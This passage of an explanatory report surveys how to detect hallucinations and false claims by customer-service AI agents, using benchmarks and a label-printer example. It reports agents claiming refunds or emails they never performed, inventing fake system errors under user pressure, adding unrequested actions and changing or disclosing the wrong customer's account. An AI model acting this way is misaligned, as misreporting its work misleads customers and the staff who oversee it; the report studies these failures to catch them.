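- A logical inconsistency describes a procedure that sounds sensible but would not work, such as one with its steps reversed.

ByteDance's test set contains 1,000 cases prone to hallucination: 481 factual, 321 of misuse, 144 of relevance and 54 of logic. These counts reflect how the company built the test and don't measure how often its agents fail.

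The factual type matters most for a seller because it covers the outdated 169-euro web page, which the other two schemes leave out. But a checker needs evidence of the current facts to apply it. The instructions to ByteDance's judging model list the service policy, the customer's question and the answer as inputs, but no separate record of current facts. If the policy text is out of date, the judge cannot detect it. Gao and colleagues report that the judge agrees with human labels 82.6 per cent of the time.

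The first version of the paper, from October 2025, included an error type that the later version drops. It covered cases where a customer said that a solution did not work or that a menu was not there, and the agent wrongly suggested it again. Such complaints are worth collecting because the customer has just checked the answer against the real product.

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) classified errors as a reader would see them. Three doctoral students in linguistics judged answers to 100 questions about a Samsung television, using the manual passage each system had received. Half the questions came from paid annotators and half from online forums, where customers often ask things the manual does not cover. Besides hallucinations, the students looked for answers that missed the question, partial answers, wrong "I don't know" replies and faulty English.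 They counted a justified "I don't know" as a success.

Of GPT-4o's 100 answers, 88 were acceptable, including 29 justified refusals. Nine were hallucinations, two were partial and one was a wrong refusal. Across all seven systems, the students found 71 hallucinations, 23 partial answers and three wrong refusals in 700 answers. GPT-4o wrongly refused 186 times in the Korean experiment, and this contrast suggests that the prompt, the language and the passages supplied matter at least as much as the model.

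The study's worked examples show that readers can make fine distinctions between answers. One customer asked whether the television had an antenna output and the standard "VESA" holes for a wall mount. The manual passage covered only the antenna. An answer that confirmed both was a hallucination, although the holes may well exist. An answer that covered only the antenna was partial, and one that also said the passage did not mention the holes was acceptable.

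Yet all three answers confirmed an antenna *output*, while the passage says only that customers can connect an antenna cable, which suggests an input. Lewis and colleagues did not object to this. People who write reference answers can overlook the same details as the agent.

In another example, a customer asked whether the television supported HDR 10, a picture format. The reply was "No, this document does not mention HDR 10". The second half is true, but the "No" will probably make the customer think the television doesn't support the format. This error fit none of the study's other categories, so it was counted as "other".

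### Which record would expose each error

The table combines the four schemes and applies them to the label-printer seller. "None" in the last column marks errors that no catalogue row or FAQ entry can reveal.

| Error | Scheme | Where it begins | Example | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Cho and colleagues; Leung and colleagues | Writing | The catalogue says 189 euros, the answer 179 | Catalogue row |
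| Confused term or lost qualifier | Cho and colleagues | Writing | "Delivery is free", when it is free only above 100 euros | FAQ entry on delivery |
| Conflict with an earlier answer | Cho and colleagues | Conversation | A 24-month guarantee later becomes 12 months | Catalogue row, which shows which answer is wrong |
| Fact cut off from its product | Leung and colleagues | Splitting | The agent gives the printer a scanner's guarantee, because the passage has lost the scanner's name | Catalogue row |
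| Wrong refusal | Cho and colleagues; Lewis and colleagues | Search or writing | "I could not find the price" | Catalogue row |
| Outdated source | Gao and colleagues | Source material | An old web page leads to an answer of 169 euros | Current catalogue row |
| Partial answer | Leung and colleagues; Lewis and colleagues | Search or writing | The answer gives the price but not the minimum order of five | Catalogue row, if the test requires the minimum order |
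| Invented detail | Cho and colleagues; Leung and colleagues | Writing | "The guarantee covers spilled coffee" | FAQ entry on the guarantee, if it mentions damage |
| Answer without evidence | Cho and colleagues; Leung and colleagues | Search or writing | The agent promises delivery in two days after finding no delivery times | FAQ entry on delivery, if it gives a time |
| Answer to another question | All four | Search or writing | Asked how to return the printer, the agent gives the deadline | FAQ entry for the question that the customer asked |
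| Unworkable procedure | Gao and colleagues | Writing | The customer should post the printer first and request a return number afterwards | FAQ entry, if it lists the steps in order |
| Opinion stated as fact | Cho and colleagues | Writing | "This is the best printer for a small office" | None; a reader has to notice it |
| Misleading wording | Lewis and colleagues | Writing | "No, the catalogue does not mention Bluetooth" | None, if the catalogue has no Bluetooth field; a reader has to notice it |
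| Repeating a failed solution | Gao and colleagues | Conversation | The customer can't find a menu and the agent names it again | None, if the FAQ names the same menu; someone has to try the printer |
| Mistake in the trusted record | Gao and colleagues | Source material | Catalogue and answer both say 189 euros, but the seller charges 198 | None; an invoice or the sales department would show it |

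None of the schemes has a separate category for an agent that misreports what its tools did, such as claiming to have cancelled an order.

A seller could use the Korean counts to estimate how many wrong answers it could find by checking against its catalogue or FAQ. The wrong numbers, confused terms, changed qualifier and wrong refusals add up to 45 of the 224 cases, or 20 per cent. In these cases the retrieved documents contained the right answer, so a seller's catalogue or FAQ probably would too. Invented details and answers without evidence account for another 138 cases, or 62 per cent. A check can settle those only if the company has written down the answer somewhere.

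## Answers that need both documents and a database: the τ-Knowledge banking test

The Korean chatbot answered from documents. Many agents also look up and change customers' accounts, so they can apply the wrong rule to an account or report a change they never made. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind of work at a fictional bank. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, released the test in March 2026.

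### An invented bank

The bank has 698 documents covering 21 product categories. Some list interest rates and fees for customers, while others explain how staff should handle a dispute or replace a card. The agent starts with 14 tools, which are functions it can call, for instance to record that it has verified a customer's identity. Another 51 tools appear only in the documents, so the agent cannot open an account unless it finds the instructions for doing so.

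The team first generated a structured database of products, with fields such as annual fee and cashback rate, and then had language models write articles from it. The designers could therefore use exact values to check that a task had only one right answer. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks then checked all 97. Few companies have documents that agree so well with their records, so conflicting sources probably cause more trouble in practice than the test shows.

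A language model plays the customer, following rules about what to reveal and when. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reports finding one in a jacket pocket. Annotators read 194 conversations and found four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have caused a correct agent to fail the task.

At the end, a program compares the bank's database with the state it should have reached, and the agent passes if they match. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) note in *Learning on the Job* that only one of the 97 tasks needs a model judge.

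### Two accounts for a design studio

In one task, the customer is Yumi Tanaka, who runs a small design studio and wants a business checking account and a business savings account. Tanaka does not want to compare options and mentions the requirements one at a time. The checking account must accept mobile deposits of $10,000 a day, charge no overdraft fees, pay at least 1 per cent interest and have a minimum balance below $10,000. The savings account must offer same-day transfers, charge no more than $15 per wire and have a minimum balance below $50,000.

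The agent has to check eight checking accounts and seven savings accounts against these requirements. Three of each qualify, and the bank's current promotions determine which to recommend. The documents include four promotion notices, but the October ones expired on 12 November 2025, two days before the simulated conversation. An agent that relies on the expired notices will choose the wrong accounts. This is the same problem as the outdated printer price, except that these notices carry dates the agent can compare with today's.

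To pass, the agent must verify Tanaka's identity, then find and call the tool that lists a customer's accounts. It must then find the tool for opening accounts and call it twice, once for the "Sky Blue" checking account and once for the "Gold Saver" savings account.

### From a quarter of tasks to half

At publication, the best agent completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and searched the documents from a command line. Shi and colleagues also gave each model exactly the documents each task required, so it didn't have to search.

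| Model | Best result with search | Given the needed documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |

Perfect retrieval raised pass rates by 7 to 16 percentage points, but the best model still failed 60 per cent of the tasks. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in using the documents, which includes working out which rule applies, doing things in the right order and calling tools with the right values. Retrieval was still necessary, since agents without any documents passed only about 2 per cent of tasks. With the whole library in the prompt, the best models passed only about 12 per cent, apparently because the irrelevant documents distracted them, as extra sources did in the experiment by Bai and colleagues.

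These scores measure success on whole tasks, not the accuracy of individual answers. A task needs 9.5 tool calls on average, and one wrong change to the database fails it. If every call had the same independent probability p of being right, a 40 per cent success rate would mean p^9.5 = 0.40, or p of about 0.91. Real calls are not independent, but the calculation shows how an agent can get most steps right and still fail most tasks.

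Shi and colleagues also ran each task four times. Given the needed documents, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26.8 per cent of tasks on all four attempts. Its average pass rate on a single attempt was 39.7 per cent, so if every task had been equally hard, four independent attempts would all have succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time. The agent therefore solved some tasks reliably but almost never solved others. A company that finds the same pattern in its own tests could let the agent handle the tasks it solves reliably and send those it rarely solves to staff.

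Shi and colleagues used language models to explain and group the failures, so the shares are approximate. About 23 per cent of the failures involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, for example, many agents considered only credit cards. Another 14.5 per cent involved products that affect one another. In one case, an agent recommended a credit card that raises the interest on savings, although a different savings account paid more without the card. In about 4 per cent, the agent believed the customer over the system. One customer said the bank had approved all the disputed transactions, and many agents credited the money although a tool had just shown that a dispute was still under review.

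Newer models do much better. In Sierra's later update, *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 20.6 per cent on all four attempts. It made about half as many searches as GPT-5.2, with more precise queries, and searched again when the customer raised something new. Some other models took the right actions and then added one that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement.

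Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists the highest scores as of 1 December 2026: 51.3 per cent for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7 for Grok 4.6 and 50.5 for Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Sierra's. None of the three models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had not yet run those companies' newest models.

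Corrections from staff may help too. Tablan and colleagues, who sell a memory system for agents, stored the right sequence of actions after each failure and let the agent consult it when the same task came up again. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. This is encouraging for recurring requests, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

### Values that change between the lookup and the answer

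An agent can call the right tool, receive the right data and still misreport it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of such errors and distinguishes four types, which the label printer can illustrate. The shares come from 2,155 faulty answers that small open models wrote without being prompted to make mistakes.

| Type | Example | Share | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
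| Answer mismatch | The tool returned 189 euros and the answer gives 179 | 14.2% | The price field in the tool's result |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds a guarantee period that the tool did not return | 29.8% | The tool's result, which has no such field; the catalogue may show whether the period is right |
| Undergeneration | The customer asked for the price and the minimum order, and the answer gives only the price | 32.7% | The customer's question read beside the tool's result |
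| Missing tool | The agent offers to reserve a printer, but has no tool for reservations | 23.3% | The list of tools available to the agent |

As in the Korean service, contradictions are a minority and additions are more common. The large share of omissions may be partly due to the models being small, as the largest had 26 billion parameters.

The full dataset has 48,741 examples, most of them artificial. The researchers often created a mismatch by changing the tool's result and leaving the answer alone. In one example, the answer gives a colour's red value as 184, but the altered result gives 95. Because a program made the change, the dataset can record exactly which words in the answer are now wrong, and a detector has to mark them. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only if the detector marks most of the wrong words and few of the right ones. A perfect score is 100.

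| Detector | Mismatch | Overgeneration | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in answers from retrieved text | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 |

Training on the same kind of data helped a great deal, but one procedure produced both the training and the test errors, as with the detector that Cho and colleagues trained. Such procedures can leave accidental clues. For example, Ivanov and colleagues found that 99 per cent of their missing-tool examples ended with an offer beginning "Would you like", and had to reword them so that detectors could not rely on the phrase.

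All four detectors were worst at finding mismatches, which are the easiest errors for an ordinary program to check for when the tool returns named fields. A company should therefore log the complete result of every tool call and compare the numbers in the answer with it before using a model to check the answer. A match shows only that the answer agrees with the lookup, which may have returned data for the wrong version of the printer.

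### Refunds that exist only in the conversation

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, although the database contains no such refund. The paper calls this false success. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive, so the company may not learn of the error for weeks.

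Advani examined 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench, an earlier Sierra test in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those conversations (36 per cent) the agent claimed success in its last message. These false claims appeared in about 6 per cent of all conversations, but in roughly 10 per cent of those about retail and airlines. In telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result, they made up only 3 per cent of failures. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

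Some of the 616 conversations may not contain a phantom action, meaning an action that the agent says it has taken but that doesn't appear in the log. Advani's program searched the last message of each failed task for phrases such as "has been refunded" or "all set". An agent that issued a refund but forgot the exchange that the customer also wanted could match that pattern. People who checked 200 of the program's labels agreed with 91.5 per cent of them. A simulated shop built for testing agents has a score for phantom actions alone.

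Model judges were bad at spotting false success. Advani had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Giving the judges the full task description did not help. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success, and they rated an honest admission of failure worse than a false claim of success.

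A much simpler detector, which counts words and pairs of words, reached about 0.83 on tasks not seen in training. If staff review the 10 per cent of conversations that each method ranks most suspicious, they find 72 per cent of the false successes with this detector and 13 per cent with the best judge. But half of the detector's warnings are false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style also made it misclassify them in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. The judges are fairly old models, and newer ones may do better.

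A company that runs its own agent can check whether a refund happened instead of inferring it from the wording. It can look in the tool log for a refund call that returned success, and in the database for a refund with the same order number and amount. Advani also recommends direct checks where the stakes are high. The word-based detector seems most useful for choosing which conversations to read when the claims are too varied to match with log entries automatically.

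### Two customers with the same name

An agent can also work on the wrong account even when everything it says matches the tool log. Retail agents in τ-bench, Sierra's original test, can look up a customer by name and zip code, but the lookup returns only the first match. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and tested 13 agents with different lookups. In the runs below, the simulated customer knew the right street and gave it if the agent asked.

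| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match, which was the other customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match, which was the right customer | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of each street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer's street matched | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

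Two of the newest models, which Zhao and colleagues ran on 40 of the tasks, still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the lookup returned the other customer first. A better model may not be able to prevent this. If everything the agent can read is the same whether one customer matches or two, then

P(acts before asking | one match) = P(acts before asking | two matches).

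Telling the agent to be careful can lower both probabilities, but it can't make the agent cautious only when a second customer exists. Ahmed's advice to stop and ask when a name matches several records works only if the lookup shows that there is more than one match.

Newer models follow up when a search result indicates that another record matches. In a separate set of tasks, the search found two matching records but showed only one, along with the count. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 acted on the visible record in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models opened the second record every time and never acted without asking.

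Hiding part of each street almost eliminated changes to the wrong account, but the agents then read the options out to the customer, naming the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen. Asking for the street first and checking it inside the lookup avoided this disclosure, and agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer matched (66.0 per cent). This assumes that the customer is truthful and knows the address, and a street is too easy to find out to prove identity.

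To detect the error, a tester has to compare the account number in the agent's call with that of the customer who made the request. The customer table shows whether anyone else has the same name and zip code. The original τ-bench tasks contain no two customers who share both, so even a perfect comparison of databases could not have found the problem. A company that serves other businesses could add two branches of one firm to its test data, since they may share a name and differ only in their delivery address.

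### Invented system faults

An agent that cannot do what the customer wants may blame a technical fault. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a GPT-4o banking agent at J.P. Morgan that was allowed to show billing data only after the customer entered a one-time password. During a test, a user threatened that "the LLM connection will die" unless the agent gave the information. The agent replied with a Python-style error message, then repeated it twice with small changes. When the user offered a one-time password, the agent carried on normally.

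According to Rodríguez and colleagues, no such error had occurred anywhere in the system. No one could have known this from the conversation alone, because real programs print messages in the same format.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the behaviour by gradually removing the agent's honest options, such as admitting to being an AI or referring the customer to another department. The agent invented no faults in 360 turns with those options available, but invented them in six of eight long sessions with most or all of the options removed. In one session, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer records and a billing module, although there was no billing module in its instructions. The agent used the correct balance if it was supplied early in a conversation, but ignored it if it came after several invented excuses. Each of those trials ran only once.

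The study used one model, now old, and conditions much harsher than a normal conversation. Some of the instructions also contained fragments of error codes, which the agent completed. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often deployed agents invent faults, but it does suggest that companies should give their agents a truthful sentence to use when they cannot help. A compliance agent that could say "I am not authorised to comment" invented nothing at a level of pressure where the other four banking agents did.

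The system's log of calls and errors exposes an invented fault. If the agent reports a timeout in the billing system at 10:42 and the log records a successful reply, or no call at all, the claim is false. Rodríguez and colleagues propose having a second model compare the claim with the log, but have not tested this. A timeout claim includes a time and a named system, so a program could check many such claims without a model.

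### A correct database and a false answer

The banking test grades the changes an agent makes to the accounts, so an agent can pass while telling the customer something false. In another of its tasks, Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because of the annual fee. The bank's rules allow the agent to waive the fee for a year, and the correct final database contains a waiver that expires on 14 November 2026. If the agent enters that waiver but tells Nakamura that the fee is gone permanently, the database still matches and the agent passes, even though Nakamura will be charged again after the waiver expires. An agent could also open the right accounts for Tanaka, misquote the wire fee and still pass.

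Questions that require no action are even harder to grade this way. When a customer only asks for a price, the database should stay the same whatever the agent answers.

Two studies indicate how much such grading can miss. In the experiment with two matching customers, agents whose lookup listed every match completed 54.9 per cent of the tasks, but only 41.6 per cent without revealing the other customer's data or changing that customer's account. About a quarter of the completed tasks therefore involved one of these errors. Advani also summarises work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who re-examined τ-bench conversations that had passed and found procedural violations in 27 to 78 per cent of them, including skipped policy checks and invented communications. They relied partly on model judges, so these percentages are less certain than a count from logs would be.

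A tester therefore has to keep the messages, the tool log and the database from the same conversation. In Nakamura's case, the waiver's expiry date is in the database and in the tool call that created the waiver, and the message to Nakamura should give the same date.

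## Checking claims against the catalogue: a simulated shop with 10,000 products

A tester who has the messages, the tool log and the database can check each claim in an answer against the relevant record. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) do this in a simulated shop in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*. They wrote the product catalogue themselves, so it is correct by definition and serves as the ground truth. A seller can use the same method with a real catalogue, but its rows may be wrong, which a later section discusses.

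### How a simulated purchase works

The catalogue lists 10,000 invented products in 19 categories, with category proportions averaged from six large retailers. The agent has eight tools that let it search the catalogue, check stock, and add items to the cart or remove them.

Before each conversation, a program chooses which products the customer will buy and when the customer will first mention each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then plays the customer, using the hidden shopping list. It has to ask as a shopper would, without quoting prices or product numbers from the search results. One conversation opens with "hey need some shirts n sneakers".

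The fixed schedule keeps the marking fair. If the customer first mentions sneakers in the ninth message, the agent isn't marked wrong for a search in the second message that found only shirts. The program also chooses only products that are in stock, so an agent that tells the customer the shop doesn't sell them is always wrong. This makes false denials easy to catch, but it leaves out customers who want something the shop doesn't have. Only ten conversations per agent include such a request, mainly to test whether agents refuse politically sensitive orders.

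The shop logs every tool call with its result. Afterwards a program repeats the successful calls in order, which reconstructs what was in the cart at each point in the conversation.

### Eight claims about a label printer

Suppose a business customer asks the printer seller's agent for two label printers. The agent replies: "I've added two LP-200 label printers to your cart and emailed you a quotation. They cost 189 euros each, 378 euros in total, and we have 14 in stock. The LP-200 prints labels up to 62 mm wide, has a 24-month guarantee and accepts recycled label rolls."

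In the method of Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, a language model first lists every concrete claim in the agent's replies and labels each one as an action, a number or an attribute, meaning a property of the product. The next step depends on the label:

- For an action, a program looks for a matching call in the tool log. If there is none, the claim is a phantom action.
- For a number, a program compares the claim with the price or stock in the catalogue, or with the reconstructed cart.
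- For an attribute, a model judge reads the product's catalogue row. It decides whether the row supports the claim, whether the claim embellishes or contradicts the row, or whether the row offers no basis for it.

Applied to the printer, the method gives these results:

| Claim | Type | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent added two printers to the cart | Action | Tool log: a successful call that added two | Supported |
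| The agent emailed a quotation | Action | Tool log: no such call | Violation |
| Each printer costs 189 euros | Number | Catalogue: 189.00 | Supported |
| The total is 378 euros | Number | Cart: 2 × 189.00 | Supported |
| There are 14 in stock | Number | Catalogue: 14 | Supported |
| Labels can be up to 62 mm wide | Attribute | Catalogue: 62 mm | Supported |
| The guarantee lasts 24 months | Attribute | Catalogue: 24 months | Supported |
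| The printer accepts recycled rolls | Attribute | Catalogue: no such field | Violation |

The overall score is

H = 1 − |B| / |V|

where V is the set of verifiable claims, B is the set of violations among them, and the bars mean the number of claims in each set. Here H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The study also reports an error rate for each type of claim. In this example, one of the two action claims was wrong, none of the three number claims, and one of the three attribute claims. These rates are more useful than H for deciding what to fix. The missing email suggests that the agent needs a quotation tool, or an instruction not to promise quotations. The recycled rolls suggest that it embellishes product descriptions.

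H gives every claim the same weight, although a customer who waits for a quotation that never comes will probably mind more than one who has to buy different labels. H also depends on how much the agent writes. If the reply had included eight more correct details, the same two errors would have given H = 1 − 2/16 = 0.875.

Both weaknesses come from an older measure, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had language models write short biographies, then split the biographies into single facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. They scored facts rather than whole sentences because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent. The researchers warned that a model can raise its score by writing less or declining to answer.

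FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, but the claim about recycled rolls is open to dispute. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde count an attribute as a violation if the catalogue row does not support it. That is reasonable for an invented product, which has no properties beyond those in its row, but not for a real printer, which may have others. If the tester leaves the recycled-rolls claim out as unresolved, as Luo and colleagues would, seven claims and one violation remain, and H rises to 0.86.

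An earlier system, *FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023), also chose a checking tool for each type of claim. It used web searches for general facts, Google Scholar for references and a short program for arithmetic. To check "30 / 3 = 10", it ran the division. The 378-euro total in the printer example also has to be checked by calculation, because no catalogue row contains it.

Splitting an answer into claims still requires a language model, and any claim the model misses is never checked. How a claim is labelled also determines which check it gets. A claim about label width contains a number, but the study's numerical check covers only prices, stock and the cart, so this claim would presumably go to the model judge. A seller with a width field in its catalogue can have a program compare the claim with that field instead, which costs less and gives the same result every time.

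### Finding the right row

To check a price, a program needs to know which product the price belongs to. In the simulated shop, the tool log contains product numbers, but an answer may mention only "the label printer". The tester should take the product from the test question rather than from the agent's lookup, which may have returned the wrong version of the product.

Newer agents also confuse products. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models for shopping advice based on a fixed set of product records. Evidence from the wrong product caused 10 per cent of the failures to meet a basic requirement.

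An answer about a large order may list a dozen products and prices. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that put together whole baskets of goods. If the judge can't match an amount to a particular product, the amount counts as missing, even if it is the right price for something in the basket. Without this rule, an answer that swapped the prices of a printer and a scanner could pass.

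### Putting both values in the same form

The catalogue and the answer may express the same fact differently, so a checker has to convert both to one form before comparing them. The following examples assume a conversation on 7 December 2026.

| Field | Catalogue | Answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of ten printers | 1890.00 EUR, excluding tax | "1.890 euros plus VAT" | Read the full stop as a thousands separator, confirm that both exclude tax, then require the same amount to the cent |
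| Guarantee | 24 months | "two years" | Convert to months and require an exact match |
| Label width | 62 mm | "about 2.4 inches" | Convert to inches and accept, since 62 mm rounds to 2.4 |
| Next delivery to the warehouse | 2027-02-01 | "in eight weeks" | Count from the date of the conversation and require the same day |
| Colour | anthracite | "dark grey" | Leave to a model judge |

Converting currencies takes more care than converting units, because exchange rates change, while an inch is always 25.4 mm. If the catalogue lists only euros and the agent quotes dollars, the checker needs the rate the seller would apply. If the seller has not set one, the claim is unresolved, even if the amount looks plausible.

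Dates cause false alarms when a judge accepts only those that appear word for word. Under the judge's instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, an expiry date counts as grounded if the agent worked it out from today's date and a period of validity. So does an amount left after subtracting what the customer has used. The judge must also check the tool results, the customer's messages and the current date before calling anything a hallucination.

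### How much difference to accept

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes a check of machine-written property advertisements that requires some fields, such as the number of bathrooms, to be exactly right but allows others, such as the address, to be approximate. A seller could likewise require exact prices, minimum orders and guarantee periods, but accept an approximate shipping weight.

For checking prices, a fixed tolerance is safer than a percentage. Li and colleagues allow a difference of 0.05 yuan, less than one euro cent, to cover rounding when several discounts apply. The question-answering contest described in *KohakuRAG* (Yeh, Ku and colleagues, 2026) allowed 0.1 per cent. That suits technical estimates, but it would let an error of 40 euros pass on an order of 40,000 euros.

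Yeh and colleagues also sorted their system's wrong numbers automatically, which helps a tester who has hundreds of them. If v is the number in the answer and v\* the correct one, their program calculates the relative error e = |v − v\*| / |v\*| and the ratio r = v / v\*. It then applies these rules in order:

1. If e is at most 0.1 per cent, the number is correct.
2. If r is within 5 per cent of a power of ten, it is a unit error.
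3. If e is below 10 per cent, it is a rounding or calculation error.
4. Anything else is a wrong value.

The second rule works only if the program leaves out 10⁰, which equals 1. Otherwise it would count 190 euros for a 189-euro printer as a unit error, because the ratio is close to 1.

The same rules can sort some possible answers about the printer:

| Price in the answer | r | e | Label | Possible cause |
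|---|---|---|---|---|
| 189.10 euros | 1.001 | 0.05% | Correct | A wrong digit, too small for the rule to catch |
| 18,900 euros | 100 | 9,900% | Unit error | The database stores prices in cents |
| 190 euros | 1.005 | 0.5% | Rounding | The agent rounded up |
| 179 euros | 0.947 | 5.3% | Rounding | The agent miscopied a digit |
| 169 euros | 0.894 | 10.6% | Wrong value | An outdated web page |
| 224.91 euros | 1.190 | 19% | Wrong value | The answer includes 19 per cent tax |

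The labels describe the size of an error and only suggest its cause. An answer of 179 euros for a 189-euro printer is not a rounding error, and 224.91 euros may be correct if it includes 19% VAT. The checker can also create an apparent unit error. If it reads "1.890 euros", the correct price of ten printers, as 1.89 euros instead of 1,890, the ratio to the true price is 0.001.

A seller can narrow down the cause by looking for the wrong number elsewhere in its records. If the answer is 219 euros and the network version costs 219, the agent has probably given the price of the wrong version. The program can also compare the number with the price before discount, the price including tax and last year's price list.

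Of the 641 errors Yeh and colleagues counted, 142 were wrong values, 85 were rounding or calculation errors and only ten were unit errors. In their example of a wrong value, the question was about GPT-4's energy use but the answer gave the figure for a smaller model, much as a shop's agent might give the price of the wrong printer. Another 172 were unnecessary abstentions, which comparing numbers cannot detect because the answer contains no numbers.

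### When the field is empty

In Li and colleagues' test, the judge labels a claim "unverifiable" if the reference value is missing, but still gives the agent no point for it. This works in a simulation where a program can calculate nearly every amount. With a real catalogue, it would penalise the agent for values the seller left out.

*RealWorldShop* (2026) instructs its shopping agent to admit uncertainty when the catalogue is incomplete, and never to invent a price, a delivery time or compatibility with another product. A seller can test an agent on this by asking whether a printer has Bluetooth when that field is empty in the catalogue. The agent passes if it says that the seller doesn't have this information.

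### Amazon's earlier check of product listings

Amazon faced a similar problem in 2024, when language models were filling in missing details in product listings. *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-phase check of the new values, designed to save money. Text matching first looked for support for each value in the seller's original listing. A language model then examined only the values that text matching had found no support for.

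For short attributes such as colour or size, exact word matching left only 7.4 per cent of the values for the language model to check, and the results beat Amazon's targets, which the paper does not disclose. For long descriptions, the method caught enough of the hallucinations, but its precision, the share of warnings that were justified, was only about a quarter of the target, and the language model in the second phase hardly helped.

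Some false alarms involved values that were common sense but not stated in the listing. For example, a model had filled in "walking" as the recommended use of a sandal, and the people who labelled the data accepted it because sandals are obviously for walking. In another case, the colour was missing from the text but matched the product photo. The method correctly flagged it as unsupported, though a customer would have found it accurate.

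The second phase used Claude 2, and a current language model would probably handle the sandal better. But the difference between short fields and descriptive text still matters, because fewer claims need a judge when a seller keeps more product information in exact fields.

### Three error rates for eight models

Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 20 to 35 billion parameters each. Each model had 160 conversations: 100 for general shopping, 50 for groceries and ten for the sensitive requests. They counted a claim as a hallucination if it failed the check for its type.

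| Model | Phantom actions | Wrong numbers | Unsupported attributes | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 23.6% | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.8% | 2.9% | 25.2% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 5.5% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.4% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 0.96 |
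| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.95 |

The percentages are averages over conversations, so a conversation with two attribute claims has the same weight as one with twenty. If one of the two claims is unsupported, that conversation counts as 50 per cent.

Every model got numbers wrong less often than it invented actions or attributes. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B made unsupported attribute claims about four times as often as the other six models, but their error rates for numbers were typical. A seller that checked only prices and stock would have preferred GPT-OSS 20B to Qwen3.6 27B, even though the catalogue didn't support nearly a quarter of GPT-OSS 20B's product descriptions.

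Sales results would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-OSS 20B filled the cart exactly as the customer wanted in 54 per cent of the general shopping conversations, the second-best result of the eight. In one of these, a customer asked for black liquorice and the agent recommended twists it described as "slightly crunchy", although according to the catalogue they are chewy. The customer chose another liquorice, and the final cart was exactly right.

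Another example shows why checking an action must include checking its timing. A customer asked Qwen3 30B to add a cap and a beanie, and the agent replied that it had added both. The customer then pointed out that the cart had not changed. The tool log contains calls that add items to the cart, but all of them came after the agent's claim. A program that searched the whole log for such calls might have accepted the claim.

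*Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents in office software, counts phantom actions separately from false claims that the whole task is complete. To catch a false claim of completion, the printer seller would compare the whole order with the customer's request.

### How much depends on the judge

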